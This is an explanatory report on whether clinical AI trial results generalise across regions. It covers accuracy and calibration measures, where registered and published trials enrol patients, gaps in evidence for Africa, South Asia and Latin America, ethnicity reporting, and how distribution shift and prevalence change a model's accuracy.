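# Generalisability of clinical AI trials across regions and the evidence gaps for non-European populations

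## What clinical AI studies measure and what it means for a result to hold elsewhere

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that use patient data to support diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. A typical system has a narrow task, such as marking a suspicious area on a mammogram, estimating a Covid-19 patient's risk of dying in hospital, or identifying people with a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Developers build these systems by fitting a model to the records of past patients from particular hospitals in particular countries. Generalisability is the extent to which the results of testing a system hold for other patients. This matters in practice because developers and health services offer clinical AI to many populations that supplied few or no patients for building and testing it.

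A clinical AI study tests an AI system on patients or their data. It may be a quick check against old records or a randomised trial, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the system. Of 4,667 primary studies in a 2026 scoping review of medical AI, 88.2% were preclinical and 2.4% were randomised trials, according to *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*. Most evidence on how a system might perform in another country is therefore likely to be accuracy figures, which measure several different things.

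### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The system gives each X-ray a score and flags the patient if the score exceeds a decision threshold, which the hospital or the manufacturer has chosen. One possible result looks like this:

| | Tuberculosis | No tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
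| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 80 of 170, or 47%. Lowering the threshold would flag more ill patients but also more healthy ones, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, give the example of ruling out heart attacks, where sensitivity comes first because a missed case is dangerous. In screening for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, needless scans, referrals and anxiety matter more.

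Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. In a place where only 20 in 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, will flag 16 of the 20 patients with the disease and 98 of the 980 patients without it. The positive predictive value falls to 14%, meaning that about six in seven alarms are false.

Each of these counts depends on a reference standard, the test or expert judgement used to decide who has the disease. This standard can be unreliable. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on 52. A model could therefore score differently in a second country just because experts there use a different threshold for diagnosing the disease.

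Sensitivity and specificity describe a model's performance at a single threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many medical papers report as the c-statistic, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Halving every patient's predicted risk would not change the ranking or the AUROC.

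Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about one in ten has the condition. A model can lose calibration while its discrimination holds. Van Calster and colleagues describe this happening to EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so it still ranked patients well. But the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end the predicted risk was more than two and a half times the actual death rate.

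Time was the cause in that case, but calibration is also typically more vulnerable than discrimination to a change of place, according to Van Calster and colleagues. Poor calibration harms patients when doctors base decisions on a risk threshold. For example, a doctor who offers a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10% will perform many unnecessary biopsies if the model overestimates that risk. The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses local data to adjust the predicted risks or the threshold and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

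### From internal test to randomised trial

In an internal test, developers hold back some of their own data and try the model on it. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training records and fails on new ones. It gives almost no information about how the model would perform in another country, because the training and test data come from the same hospitals and machines. One team trained a model on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures and obtained an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-back portion. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order. The model had apparently relied on traces of how the hospitals handled patients, which a random split could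 not expose because they were present in both the training and test data.

External validation tests a finished model on data from places or people not used to build it. It can provide direct, inexpensive evidence about another country if the data come from there. Performance usually drops. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 at external validation. Part of that drop reflected case mix, meaning patient characteristics such as age, severity and other illnesses. The validation data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to resemble one another, and similar patients are harder to rank. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, recovering about a third of the drop.

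A single external validation may not show how a model will perform elsewhere. Researchers tested one model of Covid-19 mortality on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found a pooled AUROC of 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital that adopted the model might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* reports that results for a model of recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage also depended on the choice of dataset.

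A prospective accuracy study fixes the model and the protocol before running the system on patients as they arrive. In the "silent" version, clinicians do not see the output. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this tests things that cannot be seen in old records, such as whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the volume of alerts is workable. Chen and colleagues warn against using "prospective" and "external" interchangeably, because a prospective study in the developers' own hospital provides no evidence about patients abroad, while a retrospective test on foreign records does.

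None of these designs can establish that patients are better off. To do that, researchers need to compare care with the system to care without it, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which ECG software that recognises a severe type of heart attack shortened the time to treatment. In another trial they describe, software that screens for weak pumping of the heart increased diagnoses without increasing the overall use of heart ultrasound. Neither trial established that the software improved survival. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues counted positive results in 70 of 86 trials.

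Such a trial measures the difference between two kinds of care in the places where it ran. If the usual care is already fast, software has less to improve, and if no ultrasound machine is available, a correct flag cannot be followed up. A good trial from abroad is therefore strong evidence that a system can help patients, but weaker evidence that it will help in a particular local hospital. Neither the trial nor a local check of accuracy can replace the other.

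### Reproducibility and transportability

Reproducibility is a model's ability to predict accurately for new patients from the same population. Transportability is its ability to do so for patients from "a different but plausibly related population", a definition by Justice and colleagues quoted in *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers*. The label "externally validated" can refer to a test of either. If the new patients closely resemble the original ones, as they might at a nearby hospital, external validation tests only reproducibility, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* points out. To support a claim about another country, the validation data must represent the target population, meaning the patients on whom clinicians there intend to use the system.

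In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) reviewed 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation and found that only 55.6% specified what kind of transfer the validation was for. They then compared a model's performance in the same population and in a new country, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They used leave-one-country-out validation on the five countries with the most patients, training a model of 14-day mortality on all but one country, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each country. With 5,000 training patients, the expected AUROC was 0.782 for new patients from the same population (95% credible interval 0.730 to 0.833) and 0.772 for patients in a new country (0.665 to 0.881).

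The average loss is tiny, but the interval is twice as wide, so the result in any particular new country is much harder to predict. The test was also easy, because all five countries (the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Poland) are European and followed one trial protocol. The distribution shift (any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives) would probably be larger between Europe and, say, East Africa.

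A multicentre trial enrols patients at several hospitals, which may all be in one country, while a multinational trial enrols patients in more than one country. Enrolling in more countries does not guarantee more varied patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries. In that study, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals, and every model discriminated better at the specialist centres. Patients' ages and tumour sizes differed even among the Italian cancer centres. A trial in the teaching and district hospitals of one country may therefore cover a wider case mix than one limited to university hospitals in five countries.

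A single-country trial has no variation in national guidelines, insurance or screening programmes, so it cannot show how results would differ if these changed. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. The European Medicines Agency's guideline *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials E17* (2017) treats region as a stand-in for other, often unknown, factors that change a treatment's effect.

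### Region, ancestry and income

"Non-European" can describe someone who lives outside Europe or someone whose ancestry is not European, and the evidence gap is different in each case. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a drug guideline agreed by regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, offers a way to separate the two. It distinguishes intrinsic factors, such as genetics, age, body weight and organ function, from extrinsic ones, such as medical practice, diet, pollution and socio-economic status. Medicines act on the body directly, whereas an AI system works on images and records that local staff and equipment produce, so extrinsic factors may well matter more for AI than for medicines.

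A system trained and tested mostly on White patients in British hospitals may be less accurate for Black patients in London, even though they attend the same hospitals and the scanners and national guidelines are the same. Researchers can check this within Britain by calculating sensitivity and calibration separately for Black patients, if the data include enough of them. A trial that enrolled only White patients could not test this, even if it ran in ten countries.

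A White patient in Buenos Aires may share much of their ancestry with the patients whose data trained a model but use a different health system, where doctors may diagnose later, treat differently or record different information. If a trial report breaks down participants only by ethnicity, this patient will appear well represented even if the trial enrolled no one in South America. Showing that the result holds for this patient would require data from Argentina.

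A patient in Shanghai differs from the training data in both ancestry and health system. If the model is less accurate there, a validation in Shanghai alone will not show which difference was responsible. A comparison with people of Chinese ancestry in London would help to separate the two, though migrants are not a random sample of the population they left. China also has a large share of the research, since it and the United States had the most trials in Han and colleagues' review. For a system developed in Shanghai, the evidence does not cover patients in London.

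Race and ethnicity are social classifications, whereas the US National Academies define genetic ancestry by the lines of a family tree through which a person inherited DNA. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* notes that people with similar appearance, genes and culture may fall into different racial or ethnic categories in different societies. For example, a clinic in Buenos Aires might record as White a patient whom an American dataset would list as Hispanic. Pooling ethnicity fields from several countries can therefore combine groups that have little in common.

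Income is a third axis because it affects whether a hospital has a scanner, keeps digital records and can offer a confirmatory test or treatment, and therefore what it can do with a prediction. Income groups do not match geographic regions. In the World Bank list for fiscal year 2026, high-income countries had a national income above $13,935 per person. They included Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, while Serbia, Ukraine, China and Argentina were upper-middle-income. *Who moves up and why?* (World Bank, 2026) reports that the July 2026 update moved six countries up, none of them into the high-income group.

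A country's income group is a rough guide to its hospitals. Jordan moved up to upper-middle income largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought, which did not change the equipment in its clinics. Because the groups are based on national averages, a Shanghai teaching hospital and a village clinic in western China also fall into the same one. The usual phrase "low- and middle-income countries" covers every country below the high-income line, so a review can report many trials from such countries when nearly all of them took place in Chinese hospitals.

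## Where clinical AI trials enrol patients and which regions are missing

Evidence on where clinical AI trials take place comes from trial registries and reviews of journal articles. Registries are public databases where researchers describe a trial, usually before it starts, so they include trials that were never finished or published. Reviews cover only trials with published results, and often only those published in English. In both sources, most trials stay within one country, and very few take place in Africa or South America. The sources differ on which countries host the most trials, and by how much.

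### Registered trials

Serra-Burriel, Locher and Vokinger (2023), in *Development Pipeline and Geographic Representation of Trials*, searched the World Health Organization's search platform, which combines records from more than 20 national and regional registries. They looked for trials begun between January 2010 and August 2023 whose title or description contained at least one of 16 terms, such as "machine learning" or "convolutional neural network". They screened the 2,770 matches by hand and kept 2,669 that tested a medical device with an AI component. The number of such trials grew from one in 2010 to 619 in 2022. Regulators clear most AI devices without a clinical trial, so these counts cover only some of those hospitals can buy.

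Of the 2,517 trials with a known location, 2,451 (97%) ran in a single country and 66 in more than one. China hosted 1,095 of the single-country trials, the United States 196, Japan 162, India 139 and South Korea 118. By continent, Asia had 68.8% of trials, Europe 17.8%, North America 9.4%, Australia and Oceania 2.3%, South America 0.9% and Africa 0.8%. China's lead does not extend to medical devices in general, for which the United States hosted 21,323 of 113,815 single-country trials and China 9,809.

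In *Beyond the Growth*, Kwon (2025) searched the same platform in June 2025 and found only 596 trials, even though the search covered almost two more years. The count was lower mainly because Kwon searched for four terms, and only in the field where researchers describe the intervention. Kwon also kept only trials in which AI was the core intervention or diagnostic tool, which excluded those that used it to analyse data afterwards. A trial whose intervention was registered as "computer-assisted colonoscopy", with deep learning mentioned only in the description, would appear in the first count but not the second.

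Kwon's narrower search reduced some countries' trial counts much more than others. It found 57 trials in the United States, about 29% of the earlier figure, and 238 in China, or 22%. India, the fourth-largest host in the earlier search, drops from 139 trials to 15, South Korea from 118 to 14 and Japan from 162 to 11, or 7%. Researchers in different countries probably fill in the intervention field differently, and Kwon acknowledges that registration practices can distort the apparent geographic distribution of trials.

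Multinational trials make up a larger share of Kwon's count (51 of the 585 trials with a known country, or 8.7%) than of the earlier count (66 trials, or 2.6%). Most of this difference comes from Kwon's smaller total, so the difference is not evidence that international collaboration rose between 2023 and 2025.

The ranking of continents by number of trials can reverse depending on which registry is searched. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) covered only ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry. It included 842 AI studies that began and finished between 2010 and 2023, among them observational studies and studies that used AI as a research method. Of the 806 with a known region, 299 were in Europe, 235 in North America, 192 in Asia and the Pacific, 33 in the Middle East, 10 in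 Africa and 6 in Central and South America. Asia's share was under a quarter, compared with more than two-thirds on the WHO platform. China has its own registry, which feeds the WHO platform, so a search of ClinicalTrials.gov alone misses trials that Chinese researchers registered only in China.

| | Serra-Burriel and colleagues | Kwon | Maru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | WHO platform | WHO platform | ClinicalTrials.gov |
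| Where the AI term had to appear | Title or description | Intervention field | Any of seven fields |
| Studies | 2,669 | 596 | 842 |
| Largest group | China, 1,095 single-country trials | China, 238 trials | Europe, 299 studies |
| Africa | 0.8% | Under 5% together with Latin America | 1.2% |
| South America | 0.9% | See above | 0.7%, including Central America |
| Multinational trials | 66 of 2,517 | 51 of 585 | Not counted |

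Which region ranks first for AI trials depends on the counting method, but Africa ranks last in both counts that report it separately. It has close to a fifth of the world's people but only about 1% of the trials.

### Published randomised trials

Of the 316 studies in the ClinicalTrials.gov set that finished before 2021, 65 (21%) had results on the registry or in a journal within three years. The share of completed studies with a journal article within three years differed little between high-income countries (14.5%) and upper-middle-income countries (11.5%). Africa and Central and South America had the fewest studies. One of the ten African studies led to an article in that time, and none of the six from Central and South America did.

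Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials, published in English between January 2018 and November 2023, in which the AI system influenced the care of real patients. Of these, 79 ran in one country and 54 in a single hospital or clinic. The median trial had 359 patients. The United States had 27 trials and China 26. Bangladesh, Malawi, Rwanda and Viet Nam had one each, and no Latin American country appears. China's share is 30%, compared with 45% of the registered single-country trials. The restriction to English may explain part of the difference, and it would also exclude trials published only in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

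A country can host many trials and still lack evidence about most kinds of system. Han and colleagues classed 21 of China's 26 trials as gastroenterology, where the usual product is software that marks suspicious tissue on live video during an endoscopy. A Chinese hospital choosing a colonoscopy assistant therefore has plenty of local randomised evidence, but only five Chinese trials covered all other specialties combined. The American trials were spread over many specialties. Wuhan University and three companies, Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm, ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials worldwide.

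The way reviewers group countries can also make the same trials look much more or less global. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, only four of these 86 trials took place in low- and middle-income countries. That figure must exclude China, an upper-middle-income country. Including China raises the number to about 30 and the share from 5% to 35%. The smaller figure better describes the evidence available to a district hospital in Malawi, but it needs the label "low- and middle-income countries other than China".

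In a check of 65 trials against CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting AI trials, China had the most trials with 24, compared with 12 in the United States and 5 in Japan. The check also included trials in Argentina, Mexico and India, which are missing from the list of 86.

The most recent general count, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), covers 54 randomised trials from 17 countries, found in searches up to January 2026. The United States had 17, China 8, South Korea 5, and Spain and Canada 4 each. Ceccarelli and colleagues name only one African country, Egypt, and none in South Asia or Latin America. China's share is 15%, half its share in the review of 86 trials, but the two reviews covered different kinds of trial, so the drop is not evidence that Chinese research declined. The newer review excluded studies that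 took place only in radiology settings, and 22 of its 54 trials tested chatbots and other systems that interact with people, whereas endoscopy dominated the earlier set. It also included fewer trials despite its later search date, so neither review is close to a complete count.

### Counting patients instead of trials

A trial may enrol 30 people or a million, so ranking countries by number of trials can give a sharply different order from ranking them by number of patients. The table below gives figures from Serra-Burriel and colleagues for eight countries. The last column divides the number of patients by each country's approximate population.

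| Country | Single-country trials | Patients in registered trials | Patients per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,095 | about 12 million | about 850 |
| United States | 196 | 441,282 | about 130 |
| Japan | 162 | 1.1 million | about 890 |
| India | 139 | 369,323 | about 26 |
| South Korea | 118 | 1.3 million | about 2,500 |
| Germany | 118 or fewer | 5.5 million | about 6,500 |
| United Kingdom | 118 or fewer | 3.7 million | about 5,400 |
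| New Zealand | 118 or fewer | 402,534 | about 7,700 |

China has the most trials and the most patients, but it enrolled roughly an eighth as many patients per head as Germany. The United States ranks second by trials and seventh by patients. New Zealand enrolled the most patients per head, about 300 times as many as India, which ranks fourth by trials.

Very large studies account for much of this. Australia and Oceania hosted only 2.3% of trials, but Australia and New Zealand together registered more than 1.4 million patients, an average of over 20,000 per trial. One registered trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy has 200,000 participants. Registry entries for unfinished trials also give planned enrolment, which researchers do not always reach. The patient totals are therefore a poor guide to how many hospitals or communities a country's trials covered.

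*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke, with a search updated in April 2026. Ten were run only in the United States, six in China, four in Taiwan and three in the United Kingdom. But the three British trials had the most patients, about 1,557,000, compared with about 73,000 in the Taiwanese trials, 28,000 in the American ones and 24,000 in the Chinese ones.

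A single British trial of AI stethoscopes accounts for 1,553,175 of the 1,685,717 patients in the review, or 92%. It was a cluster trial, which assigns whole groups of patients rather than individuals. The figure includes everyone in the groups, because the researchers counted new heart failure diagnoses across all of them, but clinicians probably used the stethoscope on only a small part of that population. The review's total could therefore give readers an exaggerated impression of the strength and geographic spread of the randomised evidence for AI in cardiology.

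The best unit to count depends on the purpose. Patient numbers matter for estimating accuracy in a small subgroup, such as people over 80 with kidney disease. The number of trials and hospitals matters more for judging whether a result holds when equipment or staff change. Enrolment per head better shows how much research a health system does for its size, and it can reveal gaps that raw counts hide. For example, *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* reports that 51.7% of 116 studies came from low- and middle-income countries, but that the number of studies per million women of reproductive age was 23 times higher in high-income countries. That multiple seems too large, because dividing the near-equal study counts by the two populations gives a ratio of about five, which is still a large gap.

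### Which countries take part in multinational trials

Because a multinational trial follows one protocol, researchers can compare the effect across its countries. Separate national trials usually differ in design, which makes such comparisons hard. East Asia hosts most AI trials but is almost absent from multinational ones.

In Kwon's data, only three of China's 238 trials included another country. None of the 19 trials in Taiwan, 14 in South Korea, 11 in Japan or 7 in Singapore were multinational. Kwon counts Hong Kong and Macao separately from mainland China, and both appear in the map of collaborations, so some of China's three multinational trials may have paired mainland China only with Hong Kong or Macao. In Europe, 11 of Spain's 17 trials were multinational, as were 7 of Italy's 12, 5 of Belgium's 7 and 9 of Germany's 42. Six US trials, about a tenth of the country's total, were multinational.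 The 51 multinational trials included between two and three countries on average.

Published trials follow the same pattern. Six of the seven multinational trials that Han and colleagues found involved mainly European countries, and all four international trials in the CONSORT-AI check ran at European sites. The cardiovascular review included two multinational trials, both mainly European. One tested software for planning an operation to close off a small pouch in the heart, and enrolled 181 patients in Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy and Sweden. The other tested AI guidance for treating an irregular heartbeat with small burns inside the heart, and enrolled 357 patients in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Together they enrolled 538 patients, about 0.03% of the review's total, all in high-income countries.

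The pattern extends beyond randomised trials. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that 5 of 30 dermatology AI studies spanned several continents, typically joining European and North American institutions. A study described as multinational, or even multi-continent, can therefore include only patients from wealthy countries with broadly similar hospitals.

A few multinational AI trials include Africa, South Asia or Latin America. India took part in three of Kwon's 51 trials and Brazil in two, and the map of collaborations shows that Egypt shared at least one trial with another country. These are registered trials, which may not lead to results. Neither the two cardiovascular trials nor the four in the CONSORT-AI check had a site in any of these regions.

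*Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (Valli, Tingle and colleagues, 2026) found 475 studies, of which 48 had patients from more than one income group. Most of these (34) were external validations. Only one put an AI system into use in patient care. It enrolled 19 children with cleft lip and palate in India and Switzerland, and used AI to help design 3D-printed plates for their mouths. Richer and poorer countries therefore share data for checking surgical models, but none of the 48 studies was a randomised trial that could compare a system's benefit across them.

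Serra-Burriel and colleagues attribute the absence of low- and middle-income countries to a lack of expertise, time and money for running such trials. Those shortages cannot explain why Japan, South Korea and Singapore are missing from the multinational trials, since all three are wealthy and the first two each run many trials of their own. Kwon describes China's research as oriented towards its domestic market. The same may be true of its neighbours, though this cannot be determined from these counts.

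### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Few clinical AI trials have enrolled patients in Africa. In Nigeria, a trial of 1,195 women tested an AI stethoscope and an AI reading of the electrocardiogram, both meant to detect a weakening of the heart related to pregnancy. It is the only African trial among the 31 in the cardiovascular review. In Rwanda, a trial with 136 participants tested whether AI-supported eye screening with immediate results affected how many patients took up a referral. Malawi has one trial among the 86 that Han and colleagues reviewed. *AI for Poststroke Epilepsy* looked for AI models that use brain scans to predict epilepsy after a stroke and found none built or externally validated on African data.

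Trials in low-income countries are even rarer. Among 775 completed studies with a known income group, Maru and colleagues found none in low-income countries and only 23 in lower-middle-income ones. The absence of low-income countries is specific to one registry and one set of search terms, since Valli and colleagues class Rwanda as low-income and include its eye-screening trial. Of their 475 surgical studies, five came from low-income countries, 46 from lower-middle-income ones and 305 from China. Only nine were randomised trials, with six in China and one each in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Rwanda. The Bangladeshi trial enrolled 494 people to test an eye examination that runs without a specialist, and the Pakistani one enrolled 61 children to test a diet app for use after surgery.

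South Asia is harder to classify. India has up to 139 registered trials, more than South Korea or any European country, so the region is not missing in the way that Africa is, but few published trials come from there. The cardiovascular review includes none, Ceccarelli and colleagues name no South Asian country, and Bangladesh is the only South Asian country in Han and colleagues' list. Indian researchers may publish less often, they may register many small or observational studies that reviews exclude, or the broad search terms may have captured many trials with only a minor AI component. India's count falls from 139 to 15 under Kwon's stricter criteria, which is some evidence for the last two explanations. Even 139 trials would leave India underrepresented, since they are about 6% of the single-country total and India has about a sixth of the world's people.

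Latin America is the region most often missing from published trials. None of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed or the 31 cardiovascular trials took place there, and Ceccarelli and colleagues name no Latin American country. The exceptions are the trials from Argentina and Mexico in the CONSORT-AI check. Brazil, the region's largest country, took part in seven registered trials in Kwon's count, fewer than Thailand or Turkey. The continental figure of 0.9% covers only South America, but adding Mexico and Central America would be unlikely to raise it much.

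Studies of large language models have so far had a similar regional distribution. Of the 78 in *Large language models in healthcare*, 56% came from North American institutions, 22% from East Asia and 15% from Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America each had fewer than three. These figures are based on where the researchers worked, which is a weaker guide to where patients came from than a trial's location, especially since two-thirds of the studies used benchmarks or old records.

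### Where the training data come from

The places where researchers test an AI system can differ from the places that supplied its training data. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, trained a text classifier to pick out 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019, then read two random samples of 300 to find the country that supplied the data. Of the 505 papers that named a source, 40.8% used data from the United States and 13.7% from China. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, so the combined figure is approximate. By their labels, two of the 505 papers used African data (one from Zambia and one from South Africa), seven used South Asian data, and eight used data from Brazil or Mexico.

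Even the US data came from a small part of the country. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) describes a study by Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz of five years of papers on deep-learning systems for diagnosis. Among the US studies with an identifiable location, 71% used patients from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. The study did not test whether the systems performed worse elsewhere.

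*Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI models and found a different regional order from the earlier review. Mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong produced 32% of the models, the European Union 22% and the United States 18%. Growth in Chinese research since 2019 may explain part of the difference, but the two reviews also searched differently, and Otokiti and colleagues say that their sample overrepresents China and underrepresents Africa and the Middle East. South America supplied 13 models (3.3%), a larger share than it has of registered trials, and few of the models built there seem to reach a trial.

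### Patients whose ethnicity nobody recorded

Missing regions are easy to identify from a list of trial countries, but most publications do not report ethnicity, so it is much harder to tell whether a trial in London or Chicago included enough Black or South Asian patients to test a system's accuracy for them.

Only 22 of Han and colleagues' 86 trials reported race or ethnicity. Of these, 18 were American, three were Chinese, one was South Korean and none were European. The median share of White participants in the 22 trials was 70.5%, and the share ranged from 0 to 98.4%. The four Asian trials each reported a single group, "Han Chinese" in China and "Asian" in South Korea. China's other ethnic groups number more than 100 million people, and a Chinese trial that reports only Han participants, or does not report ethnicity, provides no evidence about them.

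In the cardiovascular review, reporting of race or ethnicity varied by country. Eleven of the 31 trials reported it, made up of all three British trials, the Nigerian one, the Australian one and six from the United States. None of the 13 Asian trials or the two multinational trials did. The multinational trials are the best suited to comparing countries, but they provide no information about whether their results hold across ethnic groups within each country.

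Even when trials report patients' ethnicity, the data can be incomplete. In one of the British trials, which tested a tool for finding undiagnosed irregular heartbeats, the ethnicity of 68.9% of patients was unknown. In the AI stethoscope trial, 41.2% of the 1.55 million patients were White, and the rest includes both other ethnic groups and any patients whose ethnicity was not recorded. That trial may well have included more people of African and South Asian descent than all the African and South Asian trials in these reviews combined. If the researchers publish results by ethnic group, the results could provide evidence for those patients in Britain, but not for patients in Lagos or Dhaka, who use different health systems.

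Training data are even less well documented. Otokiti and colleagues found no ethnicity data for 84% of models worldwide and 44% of American ones. Subtracting the American models from the total leaves 326, of which only 22 (7%) gave any ethnic breakdown. Some of this difference reflects custom, since American research funders ask for race and ethnicity, while many other countries use different categories or do not collect them at all. A Japanese paper may omit the breakdown only because its authors thought it unnecessary. Even so, someone who wants to use the model in a more mixed population cannot tell which ethnic groups it was trained on.

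Demographic reporting shows little sign of steady improvement. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) examined 268 studies published in 15 leading eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. Ninety-six (36%) reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. Among studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which has a policy on including minority groups in the research it funds, reporting of race rose from 11% in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 18% in 2022 and rose to 31% in 2023. Forty-three of the 268 papers (16%) mentioned the lack of such data as a limitation.

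Recording the ethnicity of patients already in a trial is often cheaper than enrolling patients from missing regions. Enrolling patients in Malawi or Peru requires new sites, staff and money. In countries where hospitals already record ethnicity, researchers could link those records to a finished trial and publish the AI's accuracy for each group without enrolling anyone new. Where hospitals do not record it, as in much of continental Europe, researchers would have to ask the patients themselves, which is far easier at enrolment than years later.

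## How a change of country alters a model's accuracy

A model built in one country can lose accuracy in another because the disease is rarer there, patients reach hospital later, the scanners are different or doctors define the disease differently. These causes worsen different measures of accuracy. Some can be detected straight away from the new hospital's images and records, but detecting the others requires collecting local diagnoses and comparing them with the model's output.

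### Types of distribution shift

Let x be the information a model receives about a patient, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and let y be the patient's diagnosis. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two in a population. There are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes the range of X-rays that arrive at the hospital. A diagnostic model tries to estimate p(y|x), the probability that a patient with a particular X-ray has the disease. In the other split, p(y) is the prevalence, and p(x|y) describes how X-rays look in patients with the disease and in those without it.

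Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital abroad may see older patients, but a given X-ray still implies the same risk. Prevalence shift, or label shift, means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, so the disease is rarer or more common but looks the same in those who have it. The relation between signs and disease can also change, either because the disease looks different, which alters p(x|y), or because doctors diagnose the same X-ray differently, which alters p(y|x). Many papers call both changes concept shift.

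Prevalence shift also changes p(y|x), the probability of disease given the image, because the same shadow on an X-ray is less likely to mean tuberculosis where tuberculosis is rare. A different risk for the same X-ray at another hospital therefore doesn't by itself show that the disease looks different there.

The more useful distinction is whether the image determines the label or the disease determines both. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest imagining that someone edits the image on a computer. A radiologist's reading would change with the edit, so the image determines that label. A biopsy result would not change, because the tumour determines both the biopsy result and the image. The paper also adds a variable, z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which a scanner records imperfectly. This separates a change in patients' bodies, p(z), from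 a change in the scanner, p(x|z), which look alike in a formula that contains only the image x and the label y.

### Prevalence

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, as the tuberculosis example earlier showed. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in two countries, but the disease affects 10% of patients in one and 1% in the other.

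| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 10 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 18% | 10.8% |

If half of a model's alarms are correct in a country where 10% of patients have the disease, only about one in twelve will be correct in a country where 1% do, assuming the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The AUROC is the same in both countries because it does not depend on how many patients are ill.

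When a model moves to a country where the disease is rarer, its calibration worsens along with its positive predictive value. For example, an X-ray pattern might be nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. At 10% prevalence, the odds of disease before the X-ray are 1 to 9, and the pattern raises them to 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. At 1% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the pattern raises them to 1 to 11, a risk of 8.3%. A model built where prevalence is 10% would report a risk of 50% in both places.

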